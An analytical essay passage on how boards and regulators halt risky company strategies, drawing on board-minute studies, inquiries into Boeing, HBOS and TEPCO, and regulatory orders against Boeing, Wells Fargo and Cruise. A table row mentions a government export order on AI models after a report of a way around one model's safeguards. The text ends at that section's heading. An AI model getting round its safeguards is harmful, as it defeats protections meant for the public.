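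## Board minutes, recorded votes and statistical studies

Boards meet in private, so researchers seldom learn how directors vote, let alone what they say beforehand. Israel and China are exceptions. Israeli officials let two economists read the full minutes of government-owned companies, and China requires its listed companies to publish the votes of independent directors. In both countries, directors hardly ever voted against management.

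### The minutes of eleven Israeli companies

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, studied the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. It owned nine of them outright and about half of each of the other two. The 4,758 uncensored pages covered one year per company between 2007 and 2009 and recorded 2,459 items raised at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

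The boards went against the chief executive's proposal at least partly in 2.5% of decisions, and rejected it outright in 0.9%.

| What happened in the boardroom | How often |
|---|---|
| Board voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| The same, on business issues only | 1% |
| The same, on personnel and benefits only | 4.5% |
| Directors split among themselves | 2.5% of decisions |
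| Management offered more than one option | 1% of decisions |
| Board asked for more information | 8% of items |
| Board changed a proposal or shaped a new policy | 8.1% of items |
| Board discussed strategy | 1% of items |

The last row matters most for a company's core strategy, because a board can hardly stop a strategy it never discusses. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive negotiated with the candidates, chose one and then told the board. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. By contrast, one board spent two meetings deciding which employees should get a company car, and what type.

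In 63% of meetings, these boards at least once asked for more information, took some initiative or did not vote with the chief executive. But they did this mostly on audits, purchasing and staff matters.

Eleven unusual companies from one small country are a weak basis for general claims. Government ministers chose the companies' directors, who earned $185 to $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on results. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active, though probably not against a profitable strategy.

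### Who dissents in China, and what it costs them

Since 2004, listed companies in China have had to disclose which independent directors dissented, on what, and why. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers every case up to 2012 in which at least one independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. There were 859 such proposals, at about 0.6% of all board meetings. The largest group, 30%, concerned investments, mergers and restructuring, so directors sometimes objected to major business decisions.

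Despite their objections, 92% of the proposals passed. In 597 cases the dissenter was alone. Even if the independent directors had voted together, they would usually have lost, because the typical board had nine members and only three were independent. The other six could supply the five votes a proposal needs. In laboratory experiments by Gillette and colleagues, outsiders reliably blocked bad projects when they held a majority, but these directors were in the minority.

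Jiang and colleagues then compared directors who had voted differently on the same proposal. Directors dissented more if they were younger, had more press coverage or sat on more other boards. Lawyers were the most likely to object, perhaps because they understood the legal risk best, and people who ran other companies were the least likely. Directors who shared a home town, university or former employer with the company's leaders also tended not to object.

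Timing also affected dissent. Independent directors in China can serve two three-year terms, and those in their first term, who still needed management's support for a second, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their last. Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that the 60 days before either the director or the board's chair left made up 4% of an average director's tenure but contained 27% of the dissent, which makes dissent about nine times as frequent then as at other times. Directors also objected more once the chair who had appointed them was gone. Many seem to have had doubts earlier and waited until voicing them carried little risk, though some may have been leaving because of the dispute.

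Directors who dissented were more likely to lose their seats. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of other directors, and 10.7% of dissenters left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of their colleagues. These gaps are a good deal smaller than Warther's model would imply. But they may understate the risk that silent directors would have faced by dissenting, because the directors with the safest seats were the most willing to speak up.

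The two studies disagree about what happens to directors after they dissent. Ma and Khanna found that dissenters were more likely to stop being directors altogether, and estimated the average cost at over 10% of annual income. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained about 0.15 more seats each at other companies over the next three years, with the benefit going to directors who had been little known. According to Jiang and colleagues, Ma and Khanna relied on opinions that a board's independent directors issue jointly. Jiang and colleagues used individual votes, which are better evidence of what happens to one director.

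A dissenting vote that fails can still affect the company because it is public. Share prices fell by 2% or more around the announcement, banks lent the companies less, and the securities regulator nearly always investigated. In June 2004, for example, three independent directors of a company called Ha Ci objected to deals with its controlling shareholders. The regulator immediately opened an investigation, citing their dissent as the reason, and penalised both the company and its chairman. American companies do not have to publish how each director voted, so a lone dissent there does not alert investors, banks and regulators in the same way.

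Chinese regulators also punish directors who fail to act. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a study in *Management Science*, found that independent directors voted against management more often after someone in their network of fellow directors was penalized for negligence, and that the effect lasted a long time. This motive for dissent is probably weaker in Delaware, where a charter can shield directors from paying damages for carelessness.

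### What a low rate of dissent can mean

A very strong board could have a dissent rate as low as 2.5% or 0.6%, so these figures don't show that boards do whatever management wants. Suppose two boards each receive 200 proposals. Directors on the first board dislike five and vote them down. Directors on the second dislike 60, and their objections lead the chief executive to withdraw or rewrite 55 before the vote. They then reject the remaining five. Both boards have a recorded dissent rate of 2.5%, but the second has blocked or changed twelve times as many proposals.

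Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards in the Israeli minutes that each thought the proposed annual budget was far too large. One demanded a new budget with large cuts, and the coders counted this as a decision against the chief executive. At the other company, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence. The directors then approved the original budget, so the coders counted their vote as agreement.

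Boards could also approve similar plans after very different amounts of scrutiny. Two large companies asked their boards to approve expensive early retirement plans. One board accepted a single figure for the total cost and approved the plan almost immediately. The other received a detailed breakdown, asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them, and approved the plan only at the next meeting.

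Disagreement was common in the Israeli discussions, but directors in the minority often voted with the majority at the end, so much of the unanimity reflects courtesy rather than agreement. The minutes also leave out whatever directors and chief executives settled privately before the meeting, which could be a lot. In China, publication gives boards an extra reason to settle disputes in private, so Khanna and Ma suspect that dissent is rarer there than in countries with no disclosure rule. This is hard to check because votes in those countries are secret.

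All these rates also leave out decisions that never reached a vote. In a 2004 survey of Chinese companies that Jiang and colleagues cite, the chairman put 88% of proposals on the agenda, and managers, large shareholders and other insiders sponsored the rest. Directors were voting on new proposals that the people in charge wanted. A core strategy already under way needs no such approval, so a board can vote carefully on every proposal without ever deciding whether the company should continue that strategy.

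### What directors and executives report

Surveys are another way to find out whether directors hold back. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which drew on about 600 directors of American public companies, 81% indicated that their boards could challenge management on strategy more effectively. PwC had asked *how* their board could do this, which invites people to name something, so the figure probably overstates their dissatisfaction. But other answers also suggest that directors hold back. Nearly half thought their board's self-assessments lacked candour. In choosing a new director, 81% considered fit with the board's culture very important, while only 27% gave the same weight to specialised expertise in subjects such as AI or cybersecurity.

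A preference for people who fit in would tend to keep out sincere dissenters like those who did so well in Nemeth's experiments, though it need not produce timid boards. PwC and the Wharton School's *The science of boardroom decision making* reports that some directors admit their colleagues are reluctant to question management's assumptions.

Directors give a more positive account when asked about their boards' strengths. EY, another accounting firm, asked directors to pick the three areas in which their board performs best. Culture and dynamics ranked second, chosen by 53%, and the information they get from management ranked third, chosen by 50%.

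In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 41% of executives rated their board excellent or good, up from 29% in 2021. Their most common suggestion for management, made by 32%, was to be more open with the board about key risks and internal problems, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *C-Suite Weighs In on Board Effectiveness* (2026). Only 10% thought that poor access to information was hampering the board's decisions. Perhaps many executives believe that their boards get plenty of material but not always the bad news.

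### How often boards remove a chief executive

A board can replace the chief executive even if it never votes down a proposal. Four of the eleven Israeli companies changed their chief executive, or were doing so, during the year the minutes cover. In at least two of the four cases, the board forced the chief executive out, but the departure might have looked voluntary to the public.

One of these chief executives was young, good at launching projects and raising money for them, and bad at running daily operations. The performance figures got so poor that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that they wanted somebody else, and several made this clear. The chief executive found a good job at another firm, and the company announced the move with thanks for a significant contribution.

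A count of dismissals based on press releases would have missed this one. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach list earlier studies of large companies that relied on public announcements or newspapers and classed 4% to 17% of departures as forced. The true share is presumably higher, but two cases are too few to estimate by how much.

Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen's *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021) estimates how many chief executive departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. It compares how often chief executives leave after good and bad results, which avoids having to sort departures into forced and voluntary. The estimate is well above the usual counts of dismissals, so boards seem to act on poor performance much more than their voting records suggest.

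In these studies, poor performance means poor financial results, so a chief executive with a dangerous but profitable strategy would look like a success. The studies give little reason to think that a board would remove such an executive.

### Comparing companies with different boards

Comparing companies that have many independent directors with companies that have few does not reliably show whether such directors make companies safer or better run, because companies do not get their boards at random. A cautious company may appoint strict directors and also avoid risky projects, in which case its good record would owe little to the directors. A company in trouble, on the other hand, may add independent directors to reassure investors, which would make independence look harmful.

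Jiang and colleagues show that comparing directors across companies can mislead badly. In that comparison, first-term directors were, if anything, slightly more likely to dissent. Among directors voting on the same proposal, however, they were clearly less likely to. The researchers attribute this to managers holding back doubtful proposals when a board is ready to object, which leaves the boldest directors with less to vote against. Comparing votes on one proposal removes the problem because every director faces the same company, managers and plan. But this method uses only the 721 proposals on which independent directors disagreed, so it gives no information about boards where everyone stayed quiet.

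*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, examines a change in American regulations after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new rules forced some boards to add independent directors, while others already had enough. Because the affected companies did not choose when to make the change, later differences in performance are easier to attribute to the new directors. On average, performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where they could not. That fits Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a chief executive tells a strict board less. It also suggests that a board filled with outsiders may struggle to restrain a highly technical company unless the company gives them a way to find things out.

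Research on banks comes closer to testing safety. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, including the standing of the chief risk officer. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and better profits and share returns. They also followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. This makes it less likely that the banks were just reacting to losses they had already suffered, but it's still possible that careful bankers favor both powerful risk officers and safe loans.

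Any attempt to link board safety committees to accident rates would face the same difficulty. Airlines and mining companies have more reason to set up such a committee than software firms do, and a company may well create one because it has just had an accident. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if safety committees cause accidents. A better study would follow companies that a new law required to create a committee, and compare their accident rates with those of similar companies the law did not cover.

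## Inquiry reports on companies that carried on despite warnings

After a disaster, investigators can obtain papers that companies and regulators would not publish. They can often trace a warning from an engineer or risk officer to the people who could have acted on it. Inquiries and courts have done this for the aircraft maker Boeing, the British bank HBOS and the Japanese power company TEPCO. In each case, someone with the power to intervene received a warning months or years before the disaster and let the company carry on.

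### Boeing's 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a more fuel-efficient version of an airliner that dates from the 1960s. It entered service in May 2017 and was the best-selling jet in Boeing's history when one first crashed. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high, even if that sensor was faulty.

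Boeing had a warning by November 2012, after one of its test pilots reacted so slowly to a mistaken activation of MCAS in a simulator that a real aircraft could have crashed. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that congressional staff investigated for 18 months and found no evidence that Boeing shared this result with airlines or with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

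On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to respond. It had already decided that Boeing would have to redesign the software.

On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months after the crash, bringing the fleet to 387.

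The estimate implies a much smaller risk for the months before the fix than for the full 30 years. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. A fleet of 387 accumulates about 226 such years in seven months, so the chance of a crash in that time was roughly 2%. (It was somewhat higher, because the fleet would take years to grow to 4,800.) That is a terrible risk by the standards of modern aviation, but officials could still think they would probably reach the fix without a crash.

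The FAA's analysts had also assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly when MCAS misfired. The House Transportation Committee considered this far too optimistic, since a trained Boeing test pilot had failed to do so in a 2012 test. The analysts needed that result to estimate the risk, because if ten pilots in 100 failed instead of one, the chance of a crash before the fix would be about 20%.

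A review board in the FAA's Seattle office discussed the estimate on 11 December, but it is unclear how far up the agency the estimate went. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details, and the FAA refused to say who had known. When asked why the aircraft could keep flying in the meantime, Bahrami said that pilots are part of the system. In February 2019 the FAA was still describing the crash to senior members of Congress as a "one-off".

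Boeing and the FAA also re-examined the original approval of MCAS. Boeing told the FAA in December that it had not repeated its analysis of possible failures after changing the software, but that this broke no rule. The FAA's review, in draft by February, found no breach either. Boeing and the FAA were both checking whether Boeing had followed the rules, which did not establish whether the aircraft was safe to fly.

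Boeing's directors could have stopped deliveries or asked airlines to park the aircraft, but did neither. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a shareholders' suit over the directors' duty of oversight to proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). At that stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true, though many came from Boeing's own board papers. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors did not discuss it regularly, and managers had no set procedure for bringing safety problems to them. The board did not hold a call about the Lion Air crash until more than three weeks afterwards, and attendance was optional. The directors accepted the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished.

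On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people, and regulators then grounded the aircraft. Boeing's shareholders had known too little to intervene between the crashes, and their main response afterwards was to sue the directors. The court concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, and the case settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reported. The directors' insurers paid the settlement.

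The board and the regulator failed to order even a fairly modest halt. A grounding in December 2018 would only have delayed one product while Boeing rewrote some software.

### HBOS and growth in lending

HBOS's core strategy put the bank in danger. HBOS was formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax, a large mortgage lender, and Bank of Scotland, and it set out to challenge Britain's four biggest banks. It wanted a return of about 20% on shareholders' money and a 15–20% share of every important market, according to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), an inquiry report by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA). It pursued these targets mainly by lending more. Its assets grew from £477 billion in 2004 to £690 billion in 2008, and 75–80% of its lending to customers was tied to property.

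Loans grew about twice as fast as deposits, so HBOS borrowed more and more from financial markets and had to keep renewing much of that borrowing. In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and soon hardly anyone would lend to HBOS for longer than a night. On 1 October it turned to the Bank of England for emergency funds.

HBOS went on to recognise £52.6 billion of losses on its loans and investments by 2011, and IBTimes UK put the taxpayer bailout at £20.5 billion. A parliamentary commission estimated that losses in three divisions would have made the bank insolvent however it had funded itself, according to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013). The commission blamed the strategy of growing in riskier areas and called it "a fundamentally flawed business model", as quoted in The Independent's *Worse than Fred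 Goodwin!*

Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, gave the best-known warning. In testimony that the journalist Ian Fraser published in part, Moore said he had told the bank that it was going too fast, disliked challenge and was a serious risk to financial stability. He also testified that he had spoken to the board. HBOS dismissed him in 2005. Property Week reported that the former chairman, Lord Stevenson, and the former chief executive, Andy Hornby, denied before MPs that the bank had ignored his warnings.

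The accounting firm KPMG investigated the dismissal and found that Moore had not lost his job for being too robust, according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. But KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so its finding does not settle the dispute. Moore later told the parliamentary commission that staff who checked on colleagues faced threatening behaviour and reported their concerns to executives responsible for growth (City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*).

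The case against HBOS doesn't depend on Moore's word, because the FSA recorded similar worries over several years:

| Date | What the FSA saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| From late 2002 | Weak risk management | Commissioned an outside report, which confirmed the problem in 2004 |
| December 2004 | The central risk department lacked influence | Set the bank a list of improvements |
| September 2005 | Heavy exposure to commercial property, which the bank treated as low-risk | Continued a stress test, but asked for nothing else |
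| 2006 | Some progress on the improvements | Took two items on corporate lending off its formal list |
| March 2007 | Continued growth in corporate lending | Accepted an assurance that the growth was selective |
| July 2008 | Many serious weaknesses in the control of corporate lending | Had its specialists report them, about two months before the collapse |

In the stress test, the FSA asked HBOS to estimate how a catastrophe in commercial property would affect it. HBOS complained that the exercise was "over the top". It reported in November 2005 that a catastrophic loss, which it put at £10.2 billion, had a less than one in 100,000 chance of happening. According to the FCA and PRA, the FSA's supervisors accepted the results without checking them. Between 2008 and 2011, HBOS's corporate division lost £21.9 billion, mostly on commercial property.

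Such a tiny probability is reliable only if the calculation is right. Suppose a supervisor in 2005 had thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the bank's assumptions were badly wrong, and a one-in-fifty chance of a catastrophe if they were. The overall chance of a catastrophe would then have been at least one in 1,000, a hundred times the reported figure. The bank had relied on averages that took little account of how concentrated its loans were, and the FSA could have discovered this by asking.

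The FSA had powers it didn't use. The FCA and PRA list steps that a more sceptical team might have taken, such as considering limits on the growth of HBOS's assets. But the FSA did not think it should criticise a bank's business model, because it might then look like a "shadow director". Politicians also wanted light regulation that would keep Britain competitive. The supervision team changed its manager three times, and its specialists in credit risk spent nearly all their time on new international capital rules. James Crosby, HBOS's chief executive until 2006, also sat on the FSA's own board for much of this period, though the inquiry found no evidence that this influenced how the FSA supervised the bank.

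The bank's directors had even more power, since they approved the strategy. Only one of the twelve outside directors who served during the period under review had a background in banking, and that director arrived in May 2007. The board knew that the bank depended too much on borrowed money, but saw this chiefly as a possible limit on further growth. It reviewed strategy mostly through each division's annual business plan, so discussion tended to focus on performance targets, and the minutes show little debate on the main dangers. Some directors told the inquiry that they had raised points privately, as directors in the Israeli minutes may also have done, but this did not change the bank's strategy.

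In 2007, when markets began to seize up, HBOS decided to slow down. Yet lending in its corporate and international divisions stayed well above plan for the rest of the year, and many loans went to new customers. Even in 2008, the corporate division was looking for cheap assets that other banks wanted to sell. A company's management can therefore agree to slow its core strategy and still fail to make its divisions comply.

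HBOS's shareholders objected late. Most brokers recommended buying the bank's shares throughout 2007. When HBOS offered its owners £4 billion of new shares in 2008, they took up only 8.29%, showing little confidence in its prospects, but the bank still received the money because the underwriters had to buy the rest.

### TEPCO and the tsunami estimate

TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on Japan's Pacific coast, and the ground around four of its six reactors was about 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2002 a government research body concluded that an earthquake capable of causing a very large tsunami could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant.

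In June 2008 they presented the figure to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division who joined the board that month. At the end of July, Muto decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the method before TEPCO built any defences. The society had not finished the study by March 2011.

In February 2009 a manager mentioned at a meeting with TEPCO's chairman and president that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. The executives could have ordered temporary protection, such as watertight doors for the rooms with electrical equipment, or shut the reactors down until the study was finished. They did neither. The full board does not appear to have voted on the question, and shareholders did not know about the estimate.

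Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2009 a geologist on one of its expert panels, Yukinobu Okamura, pointed to evidence of an enormous tsunami in the year 869, but the regulator did not make TEPCO strengthen the plant. TEPCO did not give the regulator its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate until 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about that height flooded the site and knocked out the power for cooling. Three reactors melted down and some 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and that regulators had come to serve the industry they were supposed to supervise.

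Japanese courts have since disagreed about whether TEPCO's former executives should pay damages. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen, then worth roughly $95 billion. It held that the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to require a response. The court accepted that Muto could reasonably consult the engineers, but said the executives should have protected the plant while they waited, for instance by making its main buildings watertight. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment, holding that the executives owed nothing because the evidence had not been strong enough for them to foresee such a tsunami.

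How strong the evidence must be depends partly on the action it has to justify. In a separate criminal case, which ended in acquittals, the Tokyo District Court reasoned in 2019 that preventing the accident would have meant shutting the plant down, and that an uncertain forecast could not oblige the executives to take such a drastic step. A judge considering a smaller measure, such as watertight doors, can accept much weaker evidence.

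It is also uncertain whether the obvious precaution, a sea wall designed around the 2008 estimate, would have kept the water out. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims against the government, partly because the real tsunami was far larger than the predicted one and came from a different direction.

### The four conditions in the three cases

The three cases did not all fail on the same condition for a lasting halt:

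| Condition | Boeing | HBOS | TEPCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | FAA staff had an estimate by December 2018; the board had mostly management's assurances | The FSA saw weaknesses from 2002; the board knew about the borrowing | Senior executives knew from 2008; the regulator got the figure four days before |
| Authority | Board and FAA | Board and FSA | Executives, board and regulator |
| Willingness | Neither acted before the second crash | Little before the crisis | Executives waited for more study |
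| Lasting effect | Untested before the second crash | A decision to slow lending failed in 2007 | Untested |

Someone had the authority to order a halt at each of the three companies, but none was halted. Lack of information was an obstacle at Boeing, where the board had no process for hearing about safety, and for TEPCO's regulator. Adams and Ferreira's model, in which managers withhold information from people who might overrule them, fits both cases quite well. It doesn't fit HBOS, because the FSA had already found most of the main weaknesses itself.

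The people in charge nearly always responded to the warning. The FAA sent pilots a reminder, the FSA ordered a stress test and TEPCO commissioned a study. These were sensible steps, but each let the activity continue, and none came with a date or a result that would automatically stop it. For example, the FAA could have let the 737 MAX fly on condition that ordinary airline pilots first passed a simulator test. The FSA could have told HBOS to stop expanding its property lending until somebody had checked the stress test.

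Fear of overstepping one's role also seems to have mattered. FSA officials did not want to run a bank, and Bahrami thought that dealing with a malfunction was partly the pilots' job. Boeing's directors left the investigation to regulators, while the FAA relied on Boeing for information. If two bodies can each order a halt, each may assume the other would have done so if it were necessary.

Only the HBOS case provides evidence about a core strategy. Boeing needed to pause one aircraft model, and TEPCO needed to protect or close one plant. To become safe, HBOS would have had to give up the rapid growth it had built its plans on since the merger. Neither its board nor its regulator seriously tried to make it do so while times were good.

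### Hindsight, false alarms and Amazon

These cases have an obvious bias, because nobody would have held the inquiries if the disasters had not happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies pursue risky strategies, 20 of them end in disaster, and 18 of those 20 had received a serious warning. An investigator who reads only the files of the failures will find a warning nine times out of ten. But if 30% of the other 980 companies had also received one, there were 294 false alarms. A company with a serious warning then had a chance of disaster of

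18 / (18 + 294) ≈ 6%.

The three detailed case histories show that companies can carry on after a good warning, and how this happens. We can't learn from them how many false alarms there were, or how often boards and regulators are wrong to let companies carry on.

Hindsight, which is one reason Delaware judges defer to directors, also makes the warnings look more convincing than they did at the time. A 2005 file on HBOS would have contained complaints about commercial property alongside worries about many other things, and readers now know that the complaints about commercial property were the ones that mattered.

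The FCA and PRA point out that many of the dangerous trends had gone on for years, in some cases decades, without causing a crisis in rich countries, and that few people predicted how severe the crash would be. They think it unlikely that the FSA's leaders would have proposed tough limits on banks before the summer of 2007, and that if they had, banks and others would probably have complained that the FSA was damaging Britain's competitiveness. The FCA and PRA also doubt that any stress test that seemed plausible in 2005 would have predicted the events of 2007 to 2009.

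A fairer test is what the people in charge could easily have found out at the time. The FSA could have questioned the averages in the stress test without foreseeing the crash. The FAA could have tested its assumption about pilots on some pilots. Boeing's directors could have asked whether anyone had tested a mistaken activation of MCAS, and a truthful answer would have been alarming. TEPCO's executives are harder to judge by this standard because they did ask for a further study and experts disagreed about the 2002 assessment, although nearly three years was a long time to wait with the plant unprotected.

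The people who write inquiry reports have interests too. Democratic staff wrote the House report on Boeing, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Readers may dispute the staff's judgment that Boeing and the FAA gambled with the public's safety. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes is much harder to dismiss as politics because it comes from the agency's own documents.

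Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures* describes how MPs on Britain's Treasury Committee arranged for independent advisers to examine the regulators' report on RBS, another failed bank, because the FSA was assessing its own work. The MPs later did the same for HBOS.

Some companies carry on despite warnings and turn out to be right. Around 2000 the online shop Amazon was losing money heavily because its core strategy was to grow first and make profits later. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of cash within a year. Its shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and the autumn of 2001. The company kept growing, reported its first quarterly profit for the end of 2001 and became one of the most valuable in the world. If the board had abandoned the strategy because of Suria's report,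 it would have made a very expensive mistake.

Amazon did not entirely ignore the warning, though. It cut about 1,300 jobs in early 2001 and worked hard to reduce its costs. It was also partly lucky to have raised a large sum from European investors in February 2000, shortly before the markets turned. If it had tried to raise that money a few months later and failed, business schools might now teach Amazon as an example of arrogance.

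Amazon's critics were also warning of a different kind of loss. Its investors had chosen to take a risk and could sell their shares, whereas passengers on a 737 MAX had no idea that the FAA had estimated their chances. How good a warning has to be depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. If stopping costs *C*, and a disaster that stopping would prevent costs *L*, stopping is worthwhile on average when the chance of disaster is greater than

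*C* / *L*.

Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000. A precaution that costs 1 is worth taking if the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%, but giving up a strategy worth 300 is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 30%. If the chance after a serious warning is 6%, as in the earlier example, the company should take the precaution and keep its strategy. Companies will tend to require too high a chance of disaster before acting if other people bear much of the loss, as British taxpayers did when HBOS failed.

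A short pause is much easier to justify than abandoning a core strategy, even when either would prevent the same disaster. A pause also gives people time to check whether the alarm is false. At Boeing, a few days of testing ordinary airline crews in a simulator might well have been enough to find out.

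## Halts ordered by governments and regulators

Government orders are the clearest examples of forced halts, because a company that ignores one faces penalties or loses its right to operate. For example, regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and Boeing had to accept it. Four recent orders differed widely in how long they lasted and how directly they affected each company's core strategy.

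| Order | Legal basis | Trigger | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the 737 MAX | The FAA's emergency powers over air safety, and similar powers abroad | Two crashes that killed 346 people | 20 months in the US | New software and pilot training |
| Cap on Wells Fargo's assets | A consent order under American banking law | Abuse of customers and weak controls | 7 years and 4 months | Better governance, which outsiders reviewed |
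| Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits | California's rules for self-driving cars | A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian | Still in force 13 months later | Cruise's owner gave up on robotaxis |
| Export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | A report of a way around Fable's safeguards | 18 days | New safeguards and promises to the government |

### Grounding the 737 MAX

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA still said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two flights that crashed had gone wrong in the same way.

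Airlines had to park the 737 MAX, but Boeing could keep building it and did so for the rest of 2019, storing about 400 that it could not deliver. It then shut the production line from January to May 2020. The board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and a month later Boeing put the cost of the grounding at over $18 billion. In November 2020 the FAA let the aircraft fly again, provided that airlines installed new software that compares readings from two sensors and trained their pilots in a simulator.

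Boeing lost money because of the halt, but it kept its strategy and could still sell the same aircraft. The FAA had asked for a repair that Boeing already had strong reasons to make.

### Capping Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve's order against Wells Fargo came much closer to halting a core strategy. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's staff had opened possibly millions of accounts customers had not asked for. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve announced that the bank could not grow until it improved its governance and controls. Wells Fargo would also replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. Its shareholders had re-elected all 15 directors the previous spring, some of them narrowly.

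The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets at $1.95 trillion, according to Schroeder and Anand (2025) in *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*. It blamed a strategy that had put growth first "without ensuring appropriate management of all key risks", as quoted in MinterEllison's *Wells Fargo to halt growth over governance issues*. The cap did not require the bank to give up any existing business. British supervisors never put such a cap on HBOS.

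When the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets in 2018, the bank had 60 days to submit its plans and said it was confident of meeting the requirements (Wells Fargo, 2018). The cap lasted more than seven years. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets at the end of 2017 to $4 trillion at the end of 2024. At that pace, Wells Fargo would have passed $3 trillion.

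The cap worked rather like the laboratory boards that had to approve each project before it could start. If Wells Fargo's managers did nothing, the bank could not grow, so they had a strong reason to satisfy the regulator. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap after the bank met its conditions, which were to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the changes. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited management, the board and strict supervision, according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). It is hard to say how much each contributed. The managers and directors might have reformed the bank without the cap, but probably less urgently.

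This is good evidence that a regulator can hold back a core strategy for years. But Wells Fargo didn't abandon growth, and has been free to expand again since June 2025.

### Cruise and the end of GM's robotaxis

On 2 October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver.

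The department judged the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. It said Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a bad internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. The department had the authority to act, but it nearly missed the dragging, which was the most important fact.

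The order applied only in California, but two days later Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars everywhere else too. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, GM stopped funding robotaxis, on which it had spent over $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

Robotaxis were Cruise's core strategy, but for GM they were an expensive sideline to selling cars and trucks. California had not banned robotaxis, and Cruise's rival Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco with permits from the same department. Cruise lost a year and much of its reputation because of the suspension, which must have made quitting more attractive. Still, GM made the final decision voluntarily, and a more patient owner could have waited for the permits.

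### The order against Claude Fable 5

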